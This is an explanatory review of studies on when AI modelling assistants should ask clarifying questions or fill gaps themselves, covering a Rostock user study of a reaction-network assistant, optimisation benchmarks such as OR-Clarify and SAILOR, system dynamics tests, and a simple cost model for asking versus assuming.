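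Asking at the wrong moments can be worse than never asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested a model on conversations in which it was sometimes unclear what the speaker was referring to. Without special training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that didn't need one and failed to ask in 73.9% of the cases that did. Its average reward, which included a penalty for asking questions, was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for a version that always answered directly. After fine-tuning on examples of when to ask, it asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones.

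## What happened when experienced modellers met a learned default?

After scoring their fine-tuned Mistral model on generated descriptions, Kreikemeyer and colleagues let five scientists try it on systems from their own fields. The participants (P1 to P5) differed in modelling experience, but all were at least vaguely familiar with reaction networks and could judge the output. About a week before the sessions, the researchers sent them a list of the assistant's limits. For example, the assistant handled rate constants but not rate laws, and didn't accept starting populations. Each participant prepared a small system with one or two interactions and a larger one with four or five.

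Each supervised session lasted about an hour. Participants typed a description, tried to correct any mistakes by writing back to the assistant, and answered questions along the way. Of the ten systems, five came from ecology, two from systems biology, two from epidemiology and one from a textbook game.

With the small systems, P1 and P4 got essentially the model they expected, P5 got something close, and P2 and P3 did not. With the larger ones, only P1 got the expected result, and by then P1 had learned which wording worked with the assistant. The most experienced modellers tended to do better because their sentences already resembled reactions. Five people are enough to show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. If one of five participants has a problem, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who would have it is 0.5% to 72%.

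### The wolves that did not multiply

P2 wanted the Lotka–Volterra model. The description began with a sheep that multiplies to two sheep and ended with wolves that die at a rate of 1. The sentence in between was "A wolf hunts down a sheep with the rate k_hunt and reproduces afterwards". With S for sheep and W for wolves, the assistant returned:

2S → S + S, with constant k_mate

S + W → W, with constant k_hunt

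W → nothing, with constant 1

The hunting reaction has the same form as the predation reactions in the training data. The sheep reaction is also wrong, because it removes two sheep and puts two back. The assistant may have mixed P2's sentence with the mating reactions from its training, which have two parents on the left, but this is a guess.

Under mass action, this output gives

dS/dt = −k_hunt·S·W

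dW/dt = −W

Neither population can grow. Starting from 10 sheep and 10 wolves with k_hunt = 0.1, the wolves die out and the number of sheep falls towards 10/e, or about 3.7. The constant k_mate does not appear in the equations, so the curves would be the same whatever value P2 gave it.

P2 tried to correct the result in conversation and, when that failed, rewrote the whole description. "A sheep" became "A single sheep", and the wolf now "reproduces to two wolfs afterwards". This time the assistant returned S → 2S and W + S → W + W, as P2 intended. With k_mate = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, 10 sheep and 10 wolves happen to be the balance point of this model, so the equations keep both populations at 10.

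P2 made both changes in the same message, so we can't be sure which words fixed the hunting reaction. It was probably "to two wolfs", because that gives the number that belongs on the right of the arrow.

### Filling a gap and overriding a statement

P2's sentence mentioned births. It left open how many pups are born and whether the birth belongs in the hunting reaction or in a separate one, but every one of those readings needs some reaction that adds wolves. The assistant's output had none, so it didn't fit any reading of the description. Kreikemeyer and colleagues treat this as a case of ambiguity, in which P2 merged hunting and growth into one reaction but they had trained the model to interpret "predator hunts prey" differently. That would be a good explanation if P2 had written only "a wolf hunts a sheep", which doesn't mention births.

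An assistant that finds a gap in the description can ask the user or state its assumption. Here the user had already supplied the information and the assistant ignored it, so comparing the output with the description would have worked better. For each species that the description says reproduces, a program could check that at least one reaction increases its population. P2's first output fails this check for both the wolves and the sheep.

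Another possible explanation is that the small model struggled with sentences that describe two effects, and that the default for "hunts" had little to do with the mistake. P5's first attempt supports this. P5 also described a predator–prey system, but wrote that the hunter "reproduces by eating prey". The assistant returned hunter + prey → hunter + hunter + prey, in which the hunter breeds and the prey survives. P2's result had included the kill but left out the birth. In both cases, the assistant seems to have translated the main verb and dropped the other effect.

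If that is the cause, changing the default for "hunts" would not have helped P2 much. A simple test would be to replace "hunts down" with a neutral verb such as "meets", run both versions many times, and count how often the births disappear. The study has only a handful of transcripts, too few to establish the cause.

### P5's corrections

P5's first output also contained a reaction that created prey from nothing. The study's summary lists this output as correct with slight deviations, which is generous because predators that breed without removing prey multiply without limit.

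P5 sent three corrections. In the first, P5 wrote that prey do not appear from nothing and that a hunter consumes the prey it eats. The assistant set the rate of spontaneous appearance to zero, which has the right effect, and changed the hunting reaction to hunter + prey → hunter. The prey now died, but the hunter no longer bred, which left P5 with the same reaction as P2. The new output also left out prey births and hunter deaths.

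P5 then asked the assistant to delete the first rule, and it returned a single reaction with nothing on either side of the arrow. Finally, P5 wrote that after a meal "there are two hunters and no prey left". The assistant produced the intended hunting reaction, but with a stray plus sign that broke the syntax, and added a new reaction in which prey die of other causes. If this last output is read as a complete model, the prey can only decline and the hunters can only increase.

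P2 and P5 both got the hunting reaction they wanted by stating how many animals exist after the event. "Two hunters and no prey" is the right-hand side of the reaction in words. A user has to know the formalism to think of that phrasing, which removes much of the benefit of writing in ordinary language.

### An epidemic, a receptor and a monster

P3 described an epidemic in which infected people infect healthy ones at a rate of 5.2, recover at a rate of 3.4 and are then immune. The assistant handled typing errors such as "leathy" for "healthy", but it returned infected + healthy → infected. The healthy person disappears, as the prey does in the training data's predation reactions. A second reaction made infected people healthy again at a rate of 3.4, and a third made them immune at an unspecified rate. No reaction adds an infected person, so this model can't produce an epidemic, whatever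 the rate constants.

P3's wording was clear enough, and nobody who studies epidemics would want this result, so different modelling preferences can't explain it. The training data didn't include descriptions of infection like P3's. Mistral's pretraining data probably included the SIR model, but what Mistral learned from it didn't carry over to the task. Kreikemeyer and colleagues conclude that they would have to add each such concept to the training data.

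The assistant correctly translated P4's small model, in which a ligand binds reversibly to a receptor, even though the training data didn't cover reversible binding. P4's larger model included the sentence quoted earlier about protein C, with the unclear "it". The assistant had difficulty with the pronoun and also mistranslated the reversible binding, which it had handled correctly in the small model. The pronoun is the clearest case in the study for a clarifying question, because even a perfect translator could not have known which molecule P4 meant.

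For the larger task, P5 described a game with a monster called a wumpus. The assistant turned "a wumpus eats agents" into wumpus + agent → wumpus, the same form that had been wrong for P2's wolves. It was reasonable here because nothing in P5's description suggested that the monster breeds when it eats. So within an hour, P5 had wanted eating to produce offspring in one model but not in another.

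### Why starting again worked better than correcting

Participants generally had more success when they resubmitted a full, adjusted description than when they asked for a change. Unlike a request such as "Delete the first rule", a rewritten description looked like the inputs the model had learned to translate. The researchers prepared follow-up requests in only three handwritten samples, which they used to decide when to stop training.

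The researchers had hoped that the model would keep its conversational skills after fine-tuning. They suggest that it never learned to apply those skills to reaction networks, that fine-tuning damaged them (catastrophic interference), or both. Giving the same corrections to the original Mistral model would help separate the two explanations.

Resubmitting a description could also cause errors, because the earlier messages stayed in the conversation. In P3's larger epidemic model, infected people were supposed to die at a rate of 0.6 and recover at a rate that P3 typed as "05.", presumably meaning 0.5. The assistant instead used a recovery rate of 5.2, a number from an earlier message. This cut the average time a person stays infected from 0.91 to 0.17 units of time. Starting a new conversation would have removed the old number.

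The advantage of starting again may be specific to this prototype. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes a test in which the February 2023 version of ChatGPT did better when users built a small model first and then added detail. Current assistants edit long programs on request. They would very probably include the births in P2's model, but would still have to decide whether a birth belongs in the hunting reaction.

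Better software design can also make corrections safer. *Designing Adaptive AI Assistance for Block-Based Modelling* (Mannari, Turchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagram tool whose language model turns typed instructions into commands to create, delete or edit particular elements. The assistant can then delete one rule without rewriting the whole model, so it has fewer chances to lose the other rules.

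### What the participants asked for

The participants wanted fewer mistakes, easier editing and support for more of their fields' vocabulary. They had noticed that the assistant treated words such as "eat" differently in different contexts. They wanted it to interpret the same term the same way every time or, if it couldn't, to recognise ambiguous wording and check with the user.

Consistency would make the assistant easier to learn, since users who discovered a convention could word their descriptions to avoid it, as P1 did. But it would not have solved P2's problem, because an assistant can consistently give the wrong reaction. One fixed meaning per word would also be too rigid, because P5's two models needed different meanings. A setting that made every meal produce offspring would have suited P5's hunters but created unwanted monsters in the game.

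Kreikemeyer and colleagues conclude that future versions should let users specify their preferences or learn from past interactions. The proposal is sensible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from P2's exchange. A stated preference also helps only if the assistant follows it, and a model that did not apply "reproduces afterwards" might also not apply a standing instruction that hunting includes breeding.

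They cite an earlier study of modelling assistants as identifying the same need. However, users' preferences in that study were mostly about how the assistant should explain things, how much it should assume they know and what kind of help it should offer. They did not ask to set what a word like "hunts" means in a formal model.

### An assistant that asks first

In that earlier study, *Learning Programming of Agent-based Modeling with LLM Companions*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people while they built models in NetLogo, a programming language in which each simulated animal or person follows its own simple rules. Participants brought their own tasks, such as modelling how honeybees regulate the temperature of a hive. They worked first with ChatGPT and then with NetLogo Chat, an assistant the researchers had built and designed to ask questions. Both assistants ran on versions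 of GPT-3.5, except that three participants used GPT-4 in ChatGPT.

In the researchers' example, ChatGPT responded to a simple request by assuming the details and writing a complete program. NetLogo Chat made a plan, then chose one of four actions: ask a question, search the documentation, write an answer or apologise. Its prompt included templates for good questions, and it suggested answers that the user could select.

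In the researchers' example, a user asks the assistant to "create a predation model". The assistant asks which species to include and suggests wolves and sheep. After the user answers, it searches NetLogo's documentation and sample programs for a wolf–sheep model and uses what it finds to write its response. The user's answer determines the species but not whether eating leads to reproduction. That choice may come from whoever wrote the sample program, so an assistant can ask questions and still make unstated assumptions about the things that matter most.

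Many participants, especially the experts, liked being asked questions. E09, an expert, preferred NetLogo Chat to GPT-4 because it "makes you specify your assumptions". Another expert, E12, felt that the questions were "progressively guiding me towards a better prompt". Chen and colleagues conclude that users need assistants to assume less, clarify more and stick to what the user intends. N11, a novice, raised the worry about hidden assumptions, fearing that people could now produce models without understanding all the parameters. The researchers share this concern and call such assumptions particularly harmful in scientific modelling, where modellers must verify that the code matches the intended design.

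These are opinions about being asked questions, and the study did not measure whether the questions led to models closer to what users meant. Everyone used ChatGPT first, so practice may have made the second tool seem better. Chen and colleagues do not treat the interviews as an objective comparison of the two systems. Their finding has some support from software design, where the experts interviewed for *Automating Domain-Driven Design* (2026) found it very valuable when a language model asked follow-up questions about their terms before modelling began.

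Users don't always object to assumptions they can see. In *Co-DSL* (2026), eight students worked with a language model to define rules for room layouts. The model added a setting for equal spacing that one student hadn't requested, but the student thought it was a good idea and kept it. P2 could also see the unwanted hunting reaction, but had to know how to read it.

### Who benefits more, experts or novices?

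Chen and colleagues found that experts reported more benefits than novices, although novices had started with higher expectations. Eleven of the 13 novices began by asking for a whole model, while nine of the 17 experts began with a small part. One novice asked GPT-4 for a complete model of people promoting political views, then spent 20 minutes trying unsuccessfully to get it to fix its errors. Experts read the code and often criticised it, whereas novices mostly followed the assistant's instructions and pasted the code in.

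The researchers attribute the difference to a knowledge gap. Novices lacked the modelling concepts needed to divide up a task and the programming experience needed to find mistakes in the answer. They also had less practice working with language models.

The Rostock participants, by contrast, agreed that the assistant in its current form might help only beginners and people building simple models. Kreikemeyer and colleagues think this was probably because the assistant had not met the participants' expectations as experts. They add that a beginner may not be able to tell whether the result is correct. P4 similarly said that the assistant works best for somebody who already knows the formal language.

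The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues asked novices about their own experience, while the Rostock participants were guessing about other people. The experts in the two studies also differed in how much they stood to gain from an assistant. Only five of the 17 experts in the NetLogo study rated as experts in NetLogo itself, and neither E09 nor E12 was among them. Most of the others knew how to program or build models but were less sure of NetLogo, so an assistant that supplied the syntax saved them work. A scientist who can already write S + W → 2W gains nothing from describing it in a sentence, especially if the assistant then misinterprets it.

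Research on programming with language models mostly suggests that knowledge helps. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) tested 100 people who programmed by instructing a language model without paying attention to the code. Success correlated with achievement in computer science (r = 0.39) and with writing skill (r = 0.29). Both correlations are moderate, and the tasks did not involve scientific models, but the link with writing is relevant to people who have to describe a system in words.

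Many people who would use a modelling assistant are experts in their subject but novices in modelling. Mannari and colleagues studied eight agronomists, none of them an expert modeller, as they built diagrams of a farm that uses drones. A researcher secretly acted as the software that offered suggestions when a participant got stuck. Their recommendations include giving users brief, practical help when they have difficulty and leaving them in control. However, the agronomists did not have to check equations or reactions.

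An expert on wolves could easily miss that S + W → W leaves out wolf births. Kreikemeyer and colleagues suggest running the generated model immediately, so that users can judge its behaviour instead of its notation. This would have exposed the error in P2's first output, because a flock stuck at 3.7 sheep is obviously wrong. It would help less in deciding whether every kill or only one in ten should produce a new wolf, because both versions give believable cycles.

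## How often do current systems fill gaps without asking?

Five user sessions in Rostock are too few to show how often assistants choose an interpretation without asking. The best measurements come from business optimisation, where Ge and colleagues built OR-Clarify, a benchmark that records which gaps an assistant asks about and which it fills by itself.

### Withholding facts from a complete problem

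The researchers started from complete problems and split each one into single facts. They kept the business setting and the numbers in the description. A pseudorandom procedure then removed about half of the facts about objectives, constraints and modelling assumptions, skipping any that the remaining text already implied. This produced 100 problems with 178 missing facts, one to five per problem.

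In the courier problem described earlier, for example, the missing fact is whether the driver must return to the start. The assistant can ask questions or declare that it is ready to build the model. A language model plays the user and is given the missing facts, but it answers only what it is asked. The assistant gets credit for recovering the fact if it asks about the return trip, but not if it asks a catch-all question. The test ends before the assistant builds anything, and another language model then checks the conversation against the list of missing facts.

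The researchers sorted the facts by severity. The top group contains 75 facts that can change the problem itself, such as the courier's return. Another 83, such as whether unmet demand incurs a penalty, can leave the model incomplete or materially wrong. These 158 are the core facts. The other 20, such as whether a vehicle's schedule can run past the end of the day, are secondary.

The main score is the share of runs in which the assistant recovers every core fact, so a run that recovers two out of three counts as a failure. This score excludes six problems that have no core facts. The benchmark also counts silent assumptions. For example, an assistant makes a silent assumption if it hasn't checked whether every route ends at the depot but states in its summary that they all do. It doesn't make one if it lists the return trip as unresolved.

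### What four models asked and assumed

Ge and colleagues ran four models five times on each problem. In one version of the test, the assistant asked free-form questions. In the other, each question came with three suggested answers and a fourth option that let the user type a correction. These are the multiple-choice results:

| Model | Runs with every core fact recovered | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
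| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.9% | 0.66 | 2.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 43.4% | 0.71 | 2.0 |

With free-form questions, Claude Opus 4.8 again recovered every core fact in 58.3% of runs and made 0.42 silent assumptions per run. The other three models recovered every core fact in between 47% and 50% of runs, and none of the four reached 60% in either version. These are not the strongest models now available, so the newest assistants may do better.

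Each problem is missing 1.78 facts on average. In the multiple-choice version, Opus made silent assumptions about roughly a quarter of the missing facts, and the other models did so for about 37–40%.

The models asked questions, but often not about the missing facts. DeepSeek asked roughly 1,175 questions over 500 multiple-choice runs and fully recovered 461 of the 890 missing facts, or about four facts for every ten questions. Some of the other questions may have been sensible but about details not on the list of missing facts.

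The count of silent assumptions also understates how much guessing a finished model would contain. DeepSeek failed to fully recover 429 facts but made only about 346 silent assumptions. In most of the remaining cases, it presumably hadn't settled on an interpretation when the conversation ended, but it would have had to choose one to build the model.

A silent assumption can still be correct. If the courier does have to return, an assistant that assumes so builds the right model but gets no credit, because OR-Clarify measures whether the assistant checked. It doesn't report how often the unchecked guesses were wrong.

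Another benchmark gives some idea of how often guessing works. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rewrite complete optimisation problems as if the user had forgotten or misremembered something. For example, a production planner might report the normal capacity but forget scheduled overtime. Only 91 of the 414 test descriptions (22%) contained enough information to correct every error without asking. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, working in the researchers' system without asking questions, reached the right optimal value for 45.1%. So at least about half of its correct answers came from lucky guesses or from descriptions whose errors didn't affect the optimum.

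We can reasonably guess the default for the courier's route. In the textbook travelling salesman problem, the route is a closed loop. *OPT-Engine* (2026) reports that language models handle such textbook problems well but lose a lot of accuracy when they include even simple extra constraints, probably because the models rely on formulations that are common in their training data. An assistant that isn't told whether the driver returns to the start will therefore probably assume a closed loop, which suits a driver who has to bring the van back but not one who takes it home.

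### Keeping a list of open gaps

Ge and colleagues also tested a method for asking better questions, called InterOPT. It has two stages, which repeat at every turn:

1. The language model searches the description and the conversation for gaps that could change the formulation. It looks in six places: objectives, the scope of the decision, constraints, time limits, relationships between entities, and whether each rule is strict or flexible. It adds up to three gaps to a running list.
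2. The model decides whether to ask or stop. If it asks, it drafts three questions, each tied to an open gap on the list, and picks the one most likely to matter. The program then marks that gap as asked.

The list is only a memory aid, so the model can still signal that it is ready even when ten gaps are open.

In the multiple-choice version with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the method raised the share of runs that recovered every core fact from 50.6% to 67.5% and cut silent assumptions from 0.69 to 0.37 per run. But questions rose from 2.4 to 10.0 per run. Over 500 runs, DeepSeek recovered 156 more facts and asked about 3,840 more questions, or roughly 25 extra questions for each extra fact. The extra questions might be worthwhile for a factory's annual production plan, but few people would answer ten questions about a delivery round.

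The gain was smaller with free-form questions, from 47.2% to 53.8%. A rival method did better, recovering every core fact in 58.3% of runs. It asked 4.9 questions, against InterOPT's 4.8, and made fewer than half as many silent assumptions (0.27 per run against 0.56). Ge and colleagues adapted this method from only the interview stage of ORPilot, an optimisation assistant that begins by asking the user about objectives, decisions, constraints and data.

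InterOPT's main problem in free-form conversations was stopping too early. The model declared itself ready in 98.8% of runs, and the judge considered this premature in 40.6% of all runs. Early stopping probably explains much of the difference between the two versions, since InterOPT asked twice as many questions in the multiple-choice one. Ge and colleagues don't explain why suggested answers would make the model continue asking questions for longer.

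In a simpler free-form version, the gap-finding stage wrote the questions and determined when to stop. This version asked 9.5 questions per run and cut silent assumptions to 0.25, but recovered every core fact in only 50.6% of runs. An assistant can therefore make fewer silent assumptions without learning much more about what the user wants, for instance by listing gaps as unresolved, which is still useful to a user who reads the list.

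### Guessed numbers

OR-Clarify leaves all the numbers in the description. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the structure is there but some of the numbers are missing. One example is a food factory whose original description gave 50 workers, a 40-hour week and a weekly wage of 360 yuan. The shortened version mentions workers, hours and wages without the figures.

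SAILOR first has a language model turn the description into code for an optimisation program. If the description leaves out a number the code needs to run, such as a wage, the model makes one up. SAILOR then splits the code into its grammatical parts and compares every number with the description, so it treats 360 as a guess if that number appears only in the code.

Next, SAILOR estimates how much each guess matters. It varies the number, solves the problem again and measures how far the result moves, along with related signs such as whether the number sets a limit that the solution runs up against. These go into an importance score s between 0 and 1. The priority of a question is

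ΔH · (0.5 + 0.5·s)

where ΔH is the amount of uncertainty the answer should remove. A number that makes no difference (s = 0) keeps half of its priority, and one with the largest effect (s = 1) keeps all of it. SAILOR asks the question with the highest priority, puts the answer into the code, solves the problem again and repeats the process.

Sadeghi and colleagues tested SAILOR on 1,723 problems from seven existing datasets. They counted an answer as exact if its optimal value, such as the lowest possible cost, was within 0.01% of the correct value.

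| Dataset | Exact without questions | Exact with SAILOR | Questions per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NL4LP | 16.3% | 87.6% | 1.4 |
| EasyLP | 34.2% | 79.8% | 1.5 |
| NL4OPT | 13.2% | 78.1% | 1.4 |
| ReSocratic | 13.1% | 77.9% | 1.8 |
| IndustryOR | 15.0% | 64.3% | 2.4 |
| ComplexOR | 5.6% | 50.0% | 1.9 |
| ComplexLP | 5.7% | 27.0% | 5.7 |

Keeping the model's guesses usually gave the wrong answer, which is unsurprising because a missing value such as a wage could be almost anything. It is easier to guess whether a courier returns, since there are only two possible answers and one is the textbook default. ComplexOR has only 18 problems, so its figures are rough.

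Ranking the questions by importance brought no clear benefit. The average over the seven datasets was 66.4% with the ranking and 66.1% without it, and the released version of SAILOR leaves it off. One likely reason is that the system was allowed 30 questions per problem and needed far fewer, so it could usually ask about every guess it had found and the order hardly mattered. A limit of one or two questions would test the ranking better.

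The researchers point out that their test is circular. They chose which numbers to hide by measuring how strongly each one affected the solution, and SAILOR uses much the same measurements to choose its questions. This should have favoured the ranking, which makes the lack of a benefit more telling. Hiding numbers this way also means that the results may not apply to the numbers people really leave out.

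The quality of the first translation mattered much more. Replacing GPT-5.3-Codex with the weaker GPT-4o-mini reduced exact answers from 87.6% to 44.4% on NL4LP and from 64.3% to 9.5% on IndustryOR. On ComplexLP, only 46.0% of answers were exact even when the description included every number, so most of the failures there probably had little to do with missing information.

A formulation can give the correct answer and still be wrong. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts check 6,292 formulations written by 13 language models. For some of the models, up to 31.1% of the formulations with the correct optimal value still contained errors, such as a missing constraint that happened not to affect the solution. Such a formulation could give a wrong answer if the numbers in the problem changed.

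SAILOR's search for guesses would also miss some of the choices in a reaction network. If an assistant turns "A wolf hunts a sheep" into W + S → 2W, a similar check could flag the 2 because it doesn't appear in the description. But if the assistant writes W + S → W, the check would miss the assumption that wolves don't reproduce, because the reaction contains no added number.

### Diagrams of cause and effect

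The benchmarks closest to the wolf problem come from system dynamics, which models how quantities influence one another over time. Practitioners often start with a causal loop diagram, in which an arrow marked plus or minus shows whether an increase in one quantity raises or lowers another. A minus arrow runs from wolves to sheep, but a plus arrow runs back from sheep to wolves only if food leads to more wolves.

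*How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on such diagrams. In 24 causal-translation tests, a program wrote sentences such as "The more X there are, the fewer Y there are", with invented nouns for X and Y so that a model could not rely on what it knew about real subjects. GPT-4.5 and o1 passed every test, while the average was 49.6%. GPT-4o failed 14 tests, all because it put a minus on arrows that should have had a plus when the sentence described a decrease ("the less X, the fewer Y").

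Another 18 tests measured whether the models followed instructions, such as using at least eight feedback loops or no more than five variables in a diagram about road rage. The models averaged 66.7%, and the most common failure was producing too few loops. No model left out a variable that the instructions named, so stating exactly what the diagram must contain worked better than asking for a certain amount of complexity.

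Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran 53 tests in April 2026, including updated versions of these two kinds. Models that run on their developers' servers passed 75–89%, and the best model on the researcher's own computer passed 77%. When instructions set an upper limit, the server models still added extra links 33% of the time and the local models 49%. Local models also tended to add arrows that closed a loop the text only hinted at, and to drop arrows from the diagram they were supposed to extend. For wolves and sheep, an unrequested arrow from sheep back to wolves would be such an addition. Leitch ran each configuration with a single random seed, so small differences between models mean little.

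In May 2026, *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) reported results for seven AI models on these tasks, and the newer ones were not clearly better. On diagrams, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.7%, ahead of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro (84.9%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (79.2%). On simulation models, which have equations a computer can run, the best score was 63%. All seven AI models passed at least seven of the nine translation tests for simulation models, but none fixed more than three of seven faulty simulation models.

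None of these scores measures how often an assistant fills a gap silently. Metcalf and Schoenberg explain that the translation tests use invented worlds to ensure a single correct interpretation, so the assistant has nothing to ask about. Three other tests use real subjects, such as pandemics, where several diagrams can be right. These tests check for the links that experts consider essential and ignore extra ones, so an assistant can add its own assumptions without losing points.

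There is no rate for engineering simulation, but *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent that received an incomplete task and went straight to building the simulation, filling in the missing details itself. *MarkovSim* proposes a preliminary step in which the assistant checks the task against a list that includes the geometry, materials, loads and restraints, and asks the engineer about anything missing. Like ORPilot's interview, this step gives the assistant a fixed set of topics to cover instead of relying on it to notice each gap.

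### Why real gaps are different

The silent-assumption rates from OR-Clarify can't be read as rates for ordinary users. The researchers removed about half of the eligible facts at random, whereas people often omit what seems obvious and mention what is unusual. A manager whose drivers all return to the depot may not think to say so, while one whose drivers keep their vans overnight would probably mention it. A silent default would therefore be right more often with real descriptions than with randomly shortened ones.

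People also leave out facts because they don't realise that a model needs them. For example, a user who has forgotten about late-delivery penalties won't mention them. These gaps may be harder to notice than the artificial ones in SAILOR's shortened descriptions, which sometimes indicate what is missing with phrases such as "a stated amount for food II".

These benchmarks also treat the original problem as complete, so they measure only the gaps that its writer had already thought to fill. If the writer never considered whether a courier may arrive early and wait, an assistant gets no credit for asking.

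Each missing fact also has one recorded answer, which makes scoring possible. But as in the Rostock accuracy test, an assistant can score well by matching the test designer's conventions and still be wrong for users who mean something else.

Simulated users are also unusually well informed. In SAILOR's tests, they gave the exact number even when asked only whether a value was above or below a threshold. Real users may give a rough figure, use the wrong units or not know. To include some of these difficulties, She and colleagues paired each description that needed outside information with six kinds of user response: complete, partial, uncertain, mistaken, conflicting and unavailable. If an essential fact remains unresolved, their system refers the problem to a person instead of guessing.

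But even there, the researchers have a correct answer that the simulated user left out. A farmer who wants to model wolves may not know what fraction of kills leads to a new wolf, and there may be no reliable figure for the farmer's region. Asking would reveal that the number is unknown, which is useful, but the assistant would still have to choose a value for the model.

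## When should an assistant ask, assume, or offer several models?

A question takes up the user's time, but so does a wrong model. Let p be the probability that the likeliest reading is the one the user meant, C the cost of a wrong model and q the cost of a question. An assistant that builds the likeliest reading without asking loses (1 − p) × C on average, so it should ask when

(1 − p) × C > q

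Suppose a user loses 30 minutes to a wrong model, because they have to notice the problem, find the faulty reaction and run everything again, while answering a question takes 2 minutes. Let p be the probability that the assistant's guess is right. If p = 0.8, the user loses 6 minutes on average when the assistant guesses, so it should ask. If p = 0.95, the average loss is 1.5 minutes, so it should go ahead. The break-even point is p = 1 − 2/30, or about 0.93.

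The assistant can also model the most likely reading and state what it assumed, for example that wolves don't multiply when they eat. A user who disagrees can then reject the model before relying on it. If this cuts the time lost to a wrong assumption from 30 minutes to 5, assuming openly loses 1 minute on average at p = 0.8, half the time asking takes. It loses less time than asking as long as p is above 0.6. But this only helps users who read the statement. If a share s of users read it, a wrong assumption loses 5s + 30(1 − s) minutes on average, and at p = 0.8 assuming openly loses less time than asking only if s is above 80%.

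Most descriptions have more than one gap. With ten independent gaps and p = 0.95 for each, the rule implies guessing every time, but the chance of getting all ten right is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). If one mistake is enough to ruin the model, guessing loses 12 minutes on average. Ten separate questions would take 20 minutes, so guessing is still better. But if the user could answer all ten in one message in 8 minutes, asking would be better. Stating the ten assumptions in a list would take even less time, about 2.5 minutes plus the time to read it.

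The most likely reading of a description can be the worse guess if users are slow to notice when it's wrong. Suppose 60% of users want each kill to add a wolf (S + W → 2W). The other 40% want only the sheep to die (S + W → W), because their wolves eat mainly deer and the wolf population hardly changes. If the first group gets the wrong reaction, they see the wolves die out and lose perhaps 10 minutes. If the second group does, they see the wolves multiply until the sheep are gone, which they may believe, and lose perhaps 60. Guessing S + W → 2W therefore wastes an average of 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes, while guessing S + W → W wastes 0.6 × 10 = 6, even though fewer people want it. Asking a question that takes 2 minutes would be better than either guess.

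C also depends on what the model is for. In the earlier cull example, the percentage changes were the same whether every kill or one in ten produced a new wolf. If a user only wants those percentages, C is zero for that choice, so the assistant shouldn't ask about it, whatever the value of p.

### Why the assistant's own confidence is a poor guide

The hardest number to estimate is p. If an assistant generates several models from the same description and counts how often each reading appears, it measures the strength of its learned default, not what users mean. In the department where nine out of ten ecologists mean S + W → 2W, an assistant that always produces the other reaction would estimate p as 1 and expect guessing to waste no time. The true value is 0.1, so guessing wastes 27 minutes on average.

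Sampling a model repeatedly often fails to show that a request is ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata (2025) found in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that drawing several answers from a model did not recover the range of valid readings. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o gave the same answer all 200 times when asked for a 70/30 split.

Better evidence for p would be what other users in the field meant by the same sentence, or what this user chose last time. If the user had a standing preference that covered the case, p would be close to 1 and the assistant would not need to ask.

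### What happens when a model asks more

Dutta and colleagues, at Microsoft, tested the choice between asking and assuming with a simulated user whose fixed list of preferences singles out one reading of an ambiguous query. At each turn the assistant can answer or ask a question. If its answer violates a preference, the user states that preference. The user answers questions about anything on the list and replies "Please proceed with your best judgment" to any others. The conversation ends when an answer satisfies the whole list, or after ten turns.

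The researchers counted three signals of dissatisfaction: wrong assumptions that the user has to correct, questions about something already asked or settled, and irrelevant questions. They count irrelevant questions more leniently early on, by dividing each one by

I^(1 − r/n)

where I is the number of sensible readings, n the number of preferences and r the number settled so far. With two readings and one preference, an irrelevant question counts as half a question before the user's preference is known and as a whole one afterwards.

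They used three existing datasets of trivia questions (AmbigQA), database queries (Ambrosia) and requests for charts (nvBench 2.0). When given no hint that the queries were ambiguous, both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually answered straight away. GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation on trivia and 1.16 on charts, while Opus made 0.88 and 1.17. Both models asked few questions of any kind, so few were repeated or irrelevant. Typical mistakes included assuming that a question was about the US when the user meant the UK, or about a film when the user meant a radio programme.

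The researchers then told GPT-5.4 to clarify every ambiguity before answering and to assume nothing. They also tried a prompt they had optimised to reduce all three signals. A "clean" conversation in this table has none of the three signals.

| Task | Prompt | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Turns | Clean conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
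| Trivia | No guidance | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 31.8% |
| Trivia | Always clarify | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 24.6% |
| Trivia | Optimised | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 39.5% |
| Database | No guidance | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.84 | 36.0% |
| Database | Always clarify | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 3.33 | 17.4% |
| Database | Optimised | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 44.8% |
| Charts | No guidance | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.83 | 19.9% |
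| Charts | Always clarify | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.30 | 29.6% |
| Charts | Optimised | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 2.05 | 32.0% |

On trivia, the instruction to clarify cut wrong assumptions by about two-thirds but more than doubled the length of the conversation. Some of the extra questions only asked the user to confirm what the model had already worked out. Others asked for ever finer distinctions on a point already settled. In one case, after the user explained that "why" referred to capability rather than motivation, the model asked which kind of capability.

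For each wrong assumption avoided, asking added roughly 4.3 turns on trivia, 2.7 on database queries and 1.1 on charts. Always asking is therefore worthwhile on trivia only if a wrong assumption does more harm than about four extra turns. Dutta and colleagues attribute the better result on charts to the table's columns, which limit what can be ambiguous. A reaction network also limits where readings can differ, so asking may work relatively well there too, but these experiments didn't include any scientific models.

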